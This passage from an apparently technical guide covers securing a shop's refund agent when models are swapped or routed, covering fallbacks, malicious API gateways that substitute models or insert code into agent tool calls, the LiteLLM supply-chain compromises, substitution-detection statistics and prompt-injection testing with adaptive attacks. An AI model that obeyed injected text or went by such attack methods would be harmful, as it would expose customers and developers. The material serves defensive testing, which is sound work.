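The fallback applies only to requests that include the fallback setting. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as a retry button often build their own requests and may leave the setting out. When several agents work on one task, only the agent whose request was blocked changes model, so the task can involve two models with different weaknesses.

When a block interrupts an answer, a fallback model takes over. If the API is streaming, the fallback model continues from the text the first model had written, but it doesn't receive that model's reasoning or tool calls from the unfinished answer. Without streaming, the fallback model starts the answer again.

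Anthropic's API fallback also doesn't protect against an outage. If Fable 5 is overloaded or fails, the API returns the error without trying another model. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns a refusal. The shop would need its own fallback for outages, which would add another model to test.

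## Can an application tell which model answered?

Each response from Anthropic's API includes the name of the model that wrote it, even after a fallback. But if the shop reaches Anthropic through a gateway, the gateway passes that name on and can change it. An application usually can't tell from a single reply whether the name is correct. With many replies, it can test whether they resemble the promised model's output, but a gateway that switches models for only some requests is much harder to catch.

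The shop's security tests apply only to the model it tested. Suppose it chose Claude Opus 4.5, where attacks in the Arena succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the gateway secretly sends a tenth of all requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the rate was 8.5%. If a tenth of the malicious emails also go to Gemini, the shop's real rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8.5% = 1.3%

This is more than twice the rate the shop measured, and its records would still show Opus 4.5 for every request.

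### What a gateway can read and change

Researchers also call gateways "API routers" or "relays". A company can run gateway software on its own servers or use a gateway that someone else runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual path of a request:

1. The application sends its prompt to the gateway with a key that the gateway issued.
2. The gateway checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with a vendor and attaches that account's key.
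3. It forwards the prompt and passes the vendor's reply back.
4. It records how many tokens the request used, for billing.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway decrypts each request before sending it on over a second encrypted connection. The gateway can therefore read customers' emails, edit the system prompt, choose another model, rewrite the reply and report a false model name or token count.

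A malicious gateway could change the kettle refund from £35 to £95, or add a refund the model never requested. The checks in the refund tool's code would still apply, because they run after the reply reaches the shop. A coding agent is more exposed, since its tool calls can run commands on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) warns that these attacks are particularly effective when the agent has the most freedom to act on its own.

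### The malicious LiteLLM releases

A gateway also holds keys for several vendors, which makes its software a valuable target. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the environment variables where applications often keep their API keys. It sent what it found to a web address that only looked like LiteLLM's. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components.

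LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and puts the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI runs the site, so its timings are probably more reliable. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, while an analysis cited by Willison (2026) found 46,996 in 46 minutes. The counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time.

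On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation. In May, someone had put the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform in a public repository. The team noticed but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used it to obtain a GitHub login token with owner-level access, and then the tokens of two engineers. The attacker used one engineer's token to trigger the release and the other's to approve it.

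This version had about 49,000 downloads, and LiteLLM's public Docker images also carried the malware. The malware tried to read the gateway's database of stored vendor keys, but Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) notes that researchers haven't shown that this worked on any particular gateway. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to.

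Swapping the model behind the gateway would not have affected either attack. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing a new release. It blocked the releases used in both attacks within three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. However, waiting also delays security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them.

### Two studies of third-party gateways

Some gateways are malicious from the start. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid gateways from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call that came back and watched the result.

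One paid gateway and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen gateways used Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a planted key to steal cryptocurrency. Two of the gateways that inserted code tried to avoid detection, and a short test on harmless tasks would have missed both. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents running without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go.

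Even a gateway with an honest operator can expose its users if it forwards their requests through someone else's service. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys, and 99 credentials passed through them in 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex.

Wu and colleagues studied 20 gateways that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the vendors and ten charged the same or more. The researchers sent identical requests to the gateways and the official APIs, and repeated nearly all the tests 11 to 18 days later.

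- Answers differed from the official model's on at least one of the two models at seven of the ten cheap gateways and two of the ten others. A gap this large could still be chance (p = 0.07).
- When the researchers retested 35 combinations of gateway and model, seven changed from normal to suspicious or the other way round.
- Four gateways returned tool calls in the first round although the request had disabled tools. None did so in the second.
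- Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. At one of them, the researchers could confirm from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra tokens were a billing trick or a long hidden prompt that the gateway adds to each request. A hidden prompt would matter for security because it could change how the model responds to an injection. A difference in answers doesn't prove that another model wrote them, since new instructions, different settings or stored replies could also change the answers.

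Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious insertions in the 3,332 replies they screened. This doesn't contradict the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which found insertions at 9 of 428 gateways (2.1%). At that rate, a sample of 20 gateways would include none with insertions about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent single, harmless requests, which wouldn't trigger an attack that activates only for an autonomous agent. Neither sample was random, so neither study's percentage applies to gateways in general.

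### Substitution as a statistical test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat substitution as a choice between two hypotheses. For any prompt x, the promised model has a certain probability of writing each possible reply y. Then

honest gateway: P_observed(y given x) = P_promised(y given x) for every x

substitution: the two probabilities differ for some x

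A test can raise a false alarm about a gateway that serves the model it claims to serve, or miss one that has substituted another model. Its *power* is the chance that it flags a real substitution.

If the gateway substitutes another model for a share ρ of requests, the observed distribution is a mixture:

P_observed = (1 − ρ) × P_promised + ρ × P_substitute

Suppose the promised model answers "blue" 60% of the time when asked to name a colour, and a cheaper model does so 20% of the time. If the gateway uses the cheaper model for every reply, a test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% needs 11 replies to detect the substitution at least 80% of the time. If the gateway uses the cheaper model for 10% of replies, the share of "blue" answers falls only to 56%, and the same test needs more than 900 replies.

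A gateway that runs the promised model could also produce 56%. Most models have a *temperature* setting, and raising it makes them choose less likely words more often. At a slightly higher temperature, the promised model would say "blue" less often. The tester therefore has to compare the replies with what the promised model might write under any reasonable settings.

### Asking, scoring and comparing

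The easiest test is to ask the model what it is, which needs only ordinary access. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but correctly answered direct questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A gateway can also add a system prompt that gives the model another name, and this usually worked.

A classifier can learn to recognise models from their writing, given thousands of samples from each. In earlier work, classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series. But vendors can cut costs by *quantising* a model, which stores its weights with less precision. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish quantised models from the originals, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

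Detecting a substitution with a benchmark requires questions with known answers and the official model's score for comparison. A gateway that recognises a published benchmark can send those questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues instead selected questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models got wrong. These questions make a substitution easier to detect, but a low score still doesn't show what caused it.

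Another test, from Gao and colleagues (2024), compares whole distributions of text. The tester gives the same prompts to the gateway and to a trusted copy of the model, which must have the same settings, then measures how often the replies have the same token in the same position. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and checks how often a shuffle produces a difference as large as the real one. On smaller models, the test detected quantised versions less than 20% of the time, even when every reply came from the quantised version.

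Some APIs return the probability of each token along with the text. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities stronger evidence of which model answered than the text alone. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned up to 20 probabilities per token, but Anthropic's returned none.

### Catching a provider that substitutes 10% of requests

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual replies that the promised model would be unlikely to write. The tester runs that model on their own computer and uses it to score each reply:

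z = (sum of sₜ − Hₜ) / √(sum of σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal (negative log probability) of the token at position t under the promised model. Hₜ is the average surprisal of a token sampled from that model at the same position, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. If a reply's total surprisal is 60, the expected total is 45 and the standard deviation of the total is 4, then z = (60 − 45)/4 = 3.75.

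The test then has three steps:

1. Find the one temperature at which the scores for the whole batch average as close to zero as possible. This absorbs changes that affect every reply, such as a different temperature setting.
2. Count the replies that still score above 3.
3. Compare the count with a threshold from the real model, run under 16 to 19 different honest settings. The threshold is high enough to keep false alarms to about 5% under each of them.

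The researchers collected replies from 26 honest services, each running one of two open models. They then created test batches by mixing replies from a substitute model with replies from the promised model. The table shows the results for 200 requests, about 20 of which went to the substitute.

| Promised model and substitute | Requests | Batches with 10% substitution caught | Highest false alarm rate |
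|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B | Short replies, fixed settings | 33% | 3.5% |
| The same | Longer replies, default settings | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short replies, fixed settings | 89% | 0.3% |
| The same | Longer replies, default settings | 100% | 6.9% |

Substitutes from another model family were easier to detect. Sending 400 requests instead of 200 raised the detection rate in the first row from 33% to 62%. Two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, detected none of the 10% substitutions in short replies when required to allow for the same range of honest settings.

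The tester has to allow for these settings, though. On its own platform, Qwen's developer applies a penalty that discourages repetition. If the honest settings had not included similar penalties, *API-TAIL* would have flagged the developer's own service. But every setting the tester allows for can raise the threshold, which makes a dishonest provider harder to catch.

The test almost never detected Qwen3.6-27B as a substitute when the model ran on its developer's platform with default settings. It caught none of the batches with 10% substitution and 7% of those with 25%. When another company ran the same model, the test caught 69% of the batches with 10% substitution. How a company runs a model can therefore affect detection as much as which model it runs.

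Repeating the test catches more substitutions but also raises more false alarms. If the tests are independent and each catches a substitution 33% of the time, four tests have an 80% chance of catching it at least once. With a false alarm rate of 6.9%, a shop that tested every week would get three or four false alarms a year from a gateway that never substituted the model.

The test also requires the promised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a service that claims to run Claude or GPT. The shop would have to compare the service with the official API, as Wu and colleagues did.

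### What signatures and attested hardware can prove

A digital signature could show whether a single reply arrived unchanged. The vendor would sign each reply with a private key, and the shop's harness would check the signature with the matching public key. If a gateway changed a £35 refund to £95, the check would fail. If the signature also covered the model's name, changing the name would make the check fail too. Liu and colleagues report that no vendor enforces this kind of protection between the application and the model.

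The signature would have to cover the request too. Otherwise a gateway could, undetected, edit the system prompt before forwarding it, or answer a new email with an old signed reply that approved a refund. Many honest gateways would also have to change, because they convert replies into a common format, and any change to the signed text invalidates the signature. They could pass on the original reply along with the converted one, or keep a verifiable record of their changes.

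A signed name still proves only what the vendor claims to have run. To prove more, the vendor could run the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. The hardware signs a statement, called an *attestation*, that contains a fingerprint of the program. If the fingerprint covers the weights, the customer can check that they haven't changed. Cai and colleagues see this as more practical for large models than zero-knowledge proofs, which would prove the computation mathematically without revealing the weights but take a lot of computing power to produce. Attestation requires suitable hardware and the vendor's cooperation.

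*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the gateway in this kind of hardware, which would let the shop check the gateway's code before sending it a prompt. The shop would need evidence about both the gateway and the model, because attesting the gateway doesn't prove which model the vendor ran, and a gateway could still change the reply from an attested model.

Neither method shows that the software is safe. LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious October release, so the signature proved where the release came from but not that it was harmless. Similarly, an attestation would correctly report which version of a gateway was running, but it would protect the shop from a malicious version only if the shop knew to reject that version.

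With a closed model, the shop couldn't inspect the weights that produced the fingerprint, but it could still check whether the fingerprint had changed since its last security test. A change would reveal an update that kept the model's old name.

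## How should an application with several models be tested?

Published security scores are an easy place to start when choosing a new model. They can rule out a weak candidate, but they come from tests with other people's prompts and tools, so the developer still has to test the model in the real application. If the application has a router or fallbacks, the developer has to run the same test on every model that might answer.

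### What published rankings can hide

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 models. GPT-5 ranked first overall and scored 3.8 points higher than its predecessor, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower. One model scored 99.3 for safety but refused one in three harmless requests. Anyone who checked only the overall rank or only the safety score would miss these problems.

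When Deniz and colleagues changed how much each test counted, the models stayed in the same broad tiers, but their order within tiers changed. A developer can therefore use such a ranking to rule out the bottom tier, but not to choose between two models near the top.

NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. A score on 200 attacks shows how the model handled those attacks, but it is a less certain guide to how the model would handle similar ones, and even less certain for emails to a shop that the benchmark wasn't designed for.

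### The b3 benchmark tests one model call at a time

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) presents the b3 benchmark, designed to compare the security of models inside agents. The team included researchers from Lakera, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The benchmark consists of *threat snapshots*, each of which records an agent's state just before one call to its model. For the refund agent, a snapshot could hold the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the returns policy and the customer's email. Each snapshot also specifies where the attacker's text goes and how to score the model's output from 0 to 1. Because the harness sends the model everything it needs on each call, a tester can send the same snapshot to any model without building the database or the payment system.

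There are ten applications, each at three levels of defence:

- L1 has a system prompt with few security instructions.
- L2 has a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, more harmless material for the model to read.
- L3 adds a judge to L1. The judge is the same model as the one under test.

Bazinska and colleagues collected attacks through a game. Its 947 players each attacked one of seven models, chosen at random, and wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven attacks with the highest average score for each application and level, 210 in all. They then ran each application's 21 attacks five times at each of its three levels, which gives 21 attacks × 3 levels × 10 applications × 5 runs = 3,150 scores per model. A model's vulnerability score is the average of these. An attack that partly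 works can score between 0 and 1, so the average is not an attack success rate.

Of the 34 models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning was the most secure, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Reasoning made most models more secure, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano more vulnerable. Larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family unless they used reasoning, and then only modestly. More capable models tended to be more secure, and this link was clearer than in the Arena. However, the two most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only eighth and fourteenth in security. Closed models generally did better than open ones, perhaps partly because their vendors add guard models.

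Bazinska and colleagues suggest that the type of defence shouldn't influence the choice of model, because the same model was the most secure at all three levels of defence. This may hold for the best and worst of the 34 models but fail for two in the middle. In Huang and Deng's test, a hardened prompt nearly closed a 37-point gap between two models. The kind of task also matters, because b3's ranking of models changed between tasks such as calling a tool and writing a message.

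Anyone can run the b3 benchmark on a newer model, but the public version leaves out the strongest attacks. The public attacks scored an average of 0.18 across models, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the full benchmark. A model that scores low on the public version may therefore still be vulnerable to the stronger attacks.

After a swap, b3 can also miss weaknesses specific to the new model because of how its attacks were selected. An attack that worked perfectly on one of the seven models and failed on the other six would average only 0.14, so it would rarely make the final 210. The benchmark therefore mostly measures resistance to attacks that work across models.

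Testing a single call leaves out the rest of the application. If the model requests a £500 refund, the snapshot counts this as a successful attack, even though the shop's £100 limit would block the payment. The snapshot also assumes that the attacker's text has reached the model, so it can't show how often a search component would retrieve a malicious document. Testing an attack with several steps would require a chain of snapshots, but b3 has only single ones. b3 also doesn't measure whether a model does its job well.

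### List every model that can answer

For its own tests, the shop needs a list of every model that could handle an email: the usual model, the router's cheaper one, the safety fallback and the outage fallback. The list should also include models that act as guards or judges. If the shop reaches a vendor through a gateway, it should record both the gateway and the vendor's service.

The next step is to fix and record whatever could change a result: each model's exact version (not an alias), system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit, the guard's threshold, and the harness version.

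Turning a model's reasoning on or off can greatly change its test results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would seek more resources or power than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, which is within the noise, but with reasoning off the gap was 30.4 points. The harmful training was deliberate, so we can't expect a gap this large in a commercial model. Still, a team that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money will be using a configuration it hasn't tested.

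A model's results can vary even when its settings are fixed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that repeated calls to the same model can differ even at temperature 0, which should remove most randomness. Kaplan found that readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about three points between servers.

### Build a regression set

A *regression set* is a fixed collection of test cases that a developer reruns after every change. The shop's set needs three kinds of case.

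The attacks should include some that failed on the old model as well as those that worked, because a failed attack may work on the new one. They should also cover many different tricks, not just rewordings of one.

If the tests include no harmless requests that resemble attacks, a model could pass by refusing everything. A customer might write, "Ignore my last email, please refund the second kettle instead." This is an ordinary request, even though it contains an instruction to ignore earlier text. The shop wants to know how often each model refuses such requests.

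Tool-use cases check what the agent does when nobody is attacking it. One might contain an honest £180 claim, to test whether the model passes it to staff or splits it into two refunds of £90. In others, the order number might be missing or the database might return an empty result. The shop can also add a case for every failure it finds in use.

The shop should hide some of the test attacks from whoever writes the prompts. A developer who edits the system prompt until every stored attack fails has fitted the prompt to those attacks. If the prompt stops 95% of the attacks the developer has seen and 60% of the hidden ones, 60% is the better estimate of how well it will stop new attacks.

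### Run every model in the real harness

The shop should then run the whole regression set on every model on the list, using its own prompts, guard, tools and limits, but with a test database instead of real payments. In earlier experiments, most attacks failed when the harness changed, so results from a simplified copy may not apply to the real application.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, note that components can do well when tested separately while the system fails. A router might predict the better model for most requests and still send the most dangerous ones to the cheap model. Running the full system would reveal this, but it might rarely test a fallback that is seldom used. If 2% of requests fall back, a test with 1,000 runs gives only about 20 results for the fallback model. The shop should also send the whole test set straight to that model.

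The testing software has to record which model answered. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, does this for Claude models. Inspect logs every switch, including later requests that go straight to the fallback because of an earlier block. Its fallback setting works only with Anthropic's own API and not in batch mode, so a test run in batch mode or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services would never reach the fallback model.

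Refusals can also distort the results. If a vendor's classifier blocks a request and no fallback takes over, Inspect typically scores the run as zero, as if the model had tried the task and failed. In an attack test, the same block makes the model look robust. If the live application passes blocked requests to a fallback, neither result shows how it will respond to customers or attackers.

Some runs produce no usable result. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, 2,164 of 2,250 attempted calls produced readable decisions. The shop should count timeouts and unreadable answers separately, because treating them as failed attacks would make the less reliable model look more secure. *PACE* (2026) drops a result from its main comparison if more than 5% of the runs behind it failed for technical reasons.

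### How many runs are enough?

Suppose 300 different attacks all fail on the new model. If each had an independent chance p of working, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the upper 95% bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. When every attack fails, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives approximately this bound. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

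The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the set. It doesn't cover a new trick that an attacker invents after studying the shop, because that trick isn't a random draw from the set.

Comparing two models usually takes more runs. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂,

runs per model ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

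For rates of 2% and 4%, this is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per model.

| True rates on the two models | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 |

Small tests can find only very large differences. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) calculates that 20 runs per condition can detect a gap of about 43 percentage points. With 40 runs per group, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) had only a 21% chance of telling a rate of 10% from zero. A team that reruns 20 old attacks after a swap and sees no change therefore has very little evidence that security stayed the same.

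### Use the same cases on both models

Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because some emails are more dangerous than others whichever model reads them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question and reporting the difference with its own margin of error.

Suppose the shop runs 500 different attacks once on each model, with these results:

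| | Works on the new model | Fails on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the old model | 8 | 2 |
| Fails on the old model | 12 | 478 |

The old model's rate is 2% and the new model's is 4%. If we compare only the totals, 10 and 20 successful attacks, a difference this large has about a 6% probability when the true rates are equal. The paired comparison uses the 14 attacks that worked on just one model, 12 on the new model and 2 on the old. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these attacks would be equally likely to have worked on either one, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 1.3%. This paired comparison is McNemar's exact test, which *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) uses to compare attacks on the same items.

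Pairing the results, by running the same attacks on both models, helps here because eight of the ten attacks that worked on the old model also worked on the new one. With that much overlap, detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 4% takes about 550 cases instead of 1,140. If no attack had worked on both models, pairing wouldn't have helped. Twenty attacks would have worked only on the new model and ten only on the old one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time even if the models were equally vulnerable.

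### Ten runs of one attack are not ten attacks

The shop could also reach 300 runs by sending 30 attacks ten times each. This is much weaker evidence, because an attack that fails once on a model will probably fail again. Roughly,

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per attack, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same attack. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs give as much information as about 55 independent runs. They give only as much as 30 if each attack always works or always fails. In that case, the upper bound on the success rate after seeing no successes would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

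*evalci* (2026) cites earlier work in which the standard error was more than three times larger once the calculation accounted for repeated sampling of the same item. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as dividing the sample size by nine. Different attacks can also be related, as some of the Arena's were. *PACE* handles this by resampling whole groups of related cases when it estimates uncertainty.

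Repeats are still useful for measuring how reliable an attack is. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) ran 384 different attacks 50 times each. Using 384 attacks gives a margin of error of at most five percentage points for the share of attacks that work. Repeating each attack 50 times gives an estimate of its success rate, and further repeats barely changed those estimates.

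Real attackers can repeat an attack too. In US government tests of agent hijacking, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. For most budgets, it makes sense to run many different attacks a few times each, then give extra runs to any that succeed. The overall success rate should exclude those extra runs, because they would give the successful attacks too much weight.

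### Measure what changed, then compare the model with itself

Two models can have the same totals and still treat customers differently. Suppose the old model approves 200 of 500 ordinary claims, and so does the new one. But the new model declines 20 claims that the old one approved, and approves 20 that the old one declined. Abbas and colleagues propose a drift statistic that captures this:

drift = share of requests whose outcome differs between the two versions

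In the example, 40 of 500 outcomes changed, so drift is 8%. An outcome is a category such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or approving an action.

Measuring drift picks out the 40 claims that somebody should read, but it doesn't show whether the changes are good or bad. It also misses changes within a category, such as a refund of £95 instead of £35, so the shop has to compare the amounts separately. Abbas and colleagues recommend measuring drift on the regression set at every update and testing fresh cases that differ from that set. *RADE* is a conceptual paper, and they haven't tested the statistic on a deployed system.

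Some of the 40 changes might have happened without a swap. The shop can estimate how many by running the old model twice on the same claims. If 15 of the 500 outcomes differ between those runs, the old model's results vary by 3% on their own, which makes the 8% change after the swap look smaller. Kaplan cites a study in which a single version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 gave different answers on repeated runs 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

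Comparing a model with itself is a *null test*. Kaplan used it to check a measure of how often models gave acceptable answers. He ran each of 40 configurations twice, so the true difference between the two runs was always zero. On the questions about seeking resources, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The shop can run the same check on its attack success rate. If the old model often appears to differ significantly from itself, the significance test is probably treating related runs as independent.

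When a comparison shows no change, developers should also work out how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time. For his 30 questions about seeking resources, each in six wordings, the minimum was about 3 points when answers varied little and up to 11 when they varied more. For his 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions.

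For a completed test, Kaplan reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If the shop measures a rise of half a point in attack success, with an interval from −1 to +2, it can say that any change is probably within two points in either direction. Whether that's small enough depends on how much loss the shop can accept.

### Check the judge

A program can check whether the test database recorded a refund. Judging whether a reply misled the customer usually takes a person or another language model, and a model used as a judge makes mistakes.

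Small error rates matter when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The judge catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the 990 failed attacks, or about 20. It reports 29 successes, a rate of 2.9% instead of 1%. Staff could remove the false alarms fairly quickly by reading all 29 flagged runs. To find the missed success, they would also have to check a sample of the unflagged runs.

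In Kaplan's study, the judge caused 2% to 16% of the variation in the comparisons, and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest. When the judge scored the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Adding questions would therefore have improved his measurements more than using a better judge. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so he also compared its labels with those of human and AI reviewers.

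Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they're the same before and after a change. That is plausible for two versions of one model, but less safe to assume for a swap between vendors, because the new model's writing style may change how often the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of the old model's replies as failures and 3% of the new model's, the new model would look about one percentage point worse even if both failed equally often. People should therefore check a sample of replies from each model.

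The judge that scores the answers must stay the same throughout the comparison. If the application's main model is also the judge, swapping it changes both the answers and how the test scores them.

### Attack the new model afresh

Stored attacks were designed to beat an older model or defence, so a low success rate for them can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

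One of their methods was an automated search, in which a language model proposed changes to an attack and the search built on the versions that scored best. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompt-based defences, where the success rate with stored attacks had been as low as 1%. One defence labels trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material.

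The search also beat Meta-SecAlign, the Llama version trained to resist injections. A benchmark's stored attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. INFUSE had found Meta-SecAlign the better choice, but it also used attacks that weren't tailored to that model. Detectors that screen text for attacks did little better. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

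These figures show that a defence can hold stored attacks to a 2% success rate and still offer almost no resistance to a determined attacker. They don't predict how often attacks on the shop would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending emails wouldn't see. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test.

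People and automated tools can find different weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 people in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for automated search than for people. With the same number of queries, its automated search found 47 weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 18 for attack templates and 12 for human experts. That study covers one model, and its detector was only 89% accurate. The results needn't conflict, because a crowd competing for weeks can try far more ideas than a few experts with a fixed number of queries.

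The shop could give its system prompt, its tool descriptions and the guard's verdicts to a tester and an automated tool, and allow a fixed number of attempts on the new model. It has to put the same effort into attacking the old model, or the new one may look worse simply because people tried harder to break it. The shop can then add any attacks that work to the regression set.

If a fresh attack finds nothing, the model may still be insecure, because an unsuccessful test doesn't prove that a defence works, as Nasr and colleagues point out.

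### Handoffs multiply the tests

If any of five models can take over from any other partway through a conversation, there are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs to test. At 1,140 runs each, that would take 22,800 runs, compared with 5,700 for the five models alone. In Ganz and colleagues' study, a coding task with Opus 4.7 cost $0.72 on average. At that price per run, testing every pair would cost about $16,400. Testing switches at three points in the conversation would triple that cost.

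Many of those pairs never occur. A safety fallback may go in only one direction, and a router that picks a model once per conversation causes no handoffs. The shop can also save work by storing each model's half-finished conversations and reusing them with every possible successor. About 80 runs per pair would be enough to detect an increase from 20% to 40%, and the shop could then test the suspicious pairs more thoroughly. This first pass would probably miss a smaller increase.

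With many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance. Testing all 15 pairs of six equally secure models at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.75 false findings. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 15 and accept a difference only if its p-value is below 0.33%. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, and concluded that claims about which model is better need this kind of correction and should pair the models' results question by question.

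Changing the application may take less work than testing every handoff. The shop could keep each conversation on one model unless that model fails. When a switch is unavoidable, the harness could give the next model the order record and the customer's emails without the previous model's replies. The shop would then have far fewer combinations to test, although the customer might have to repeat something.

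### Release to a few customers first

After these tests, the shop can send a small share of real emails to the new model. It should keep each conversation with one model, since splitting the messages between models would create handoffs. A lower refund limit during the trial would reduce the cost of a mistake.

A small trial that finds no problems is good evidence about common faults but almost none about security. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 emails a day and gives 5% of them to the new model for a week, or 700 emails in total. If none gets a blank reply, the true rate of blank replies is probably below 0.4%. But if one email in 1,000 is malicious, the new model will probably receive at most one attack.

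Attackers may still find the new model. If the shop assigns each email to a model independently, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 64% chance of reaching the new model at least once. Assigning models by customer account makes this harder, unless the attacker can open many accounts.

### Monitor, and keep a way back

Monitoring has to continue after the full release, because the vendor can change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 under the same API name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In March 2026, NIST researchers wrote of a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use as well as test them before release.

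The shop can log which model wrote each reply and track the share of claims that it approves, declines or passes to staff. Sudden changes in refusals, fallbacks or refunds just below £100 would also be worth checking. But customers' emails change over time, so a rise in refunds might come from a faulty batch of kettles rather than a change in the model. Rerunning part of the regression set each week helps to tell the two apart because the test emails stay the same.

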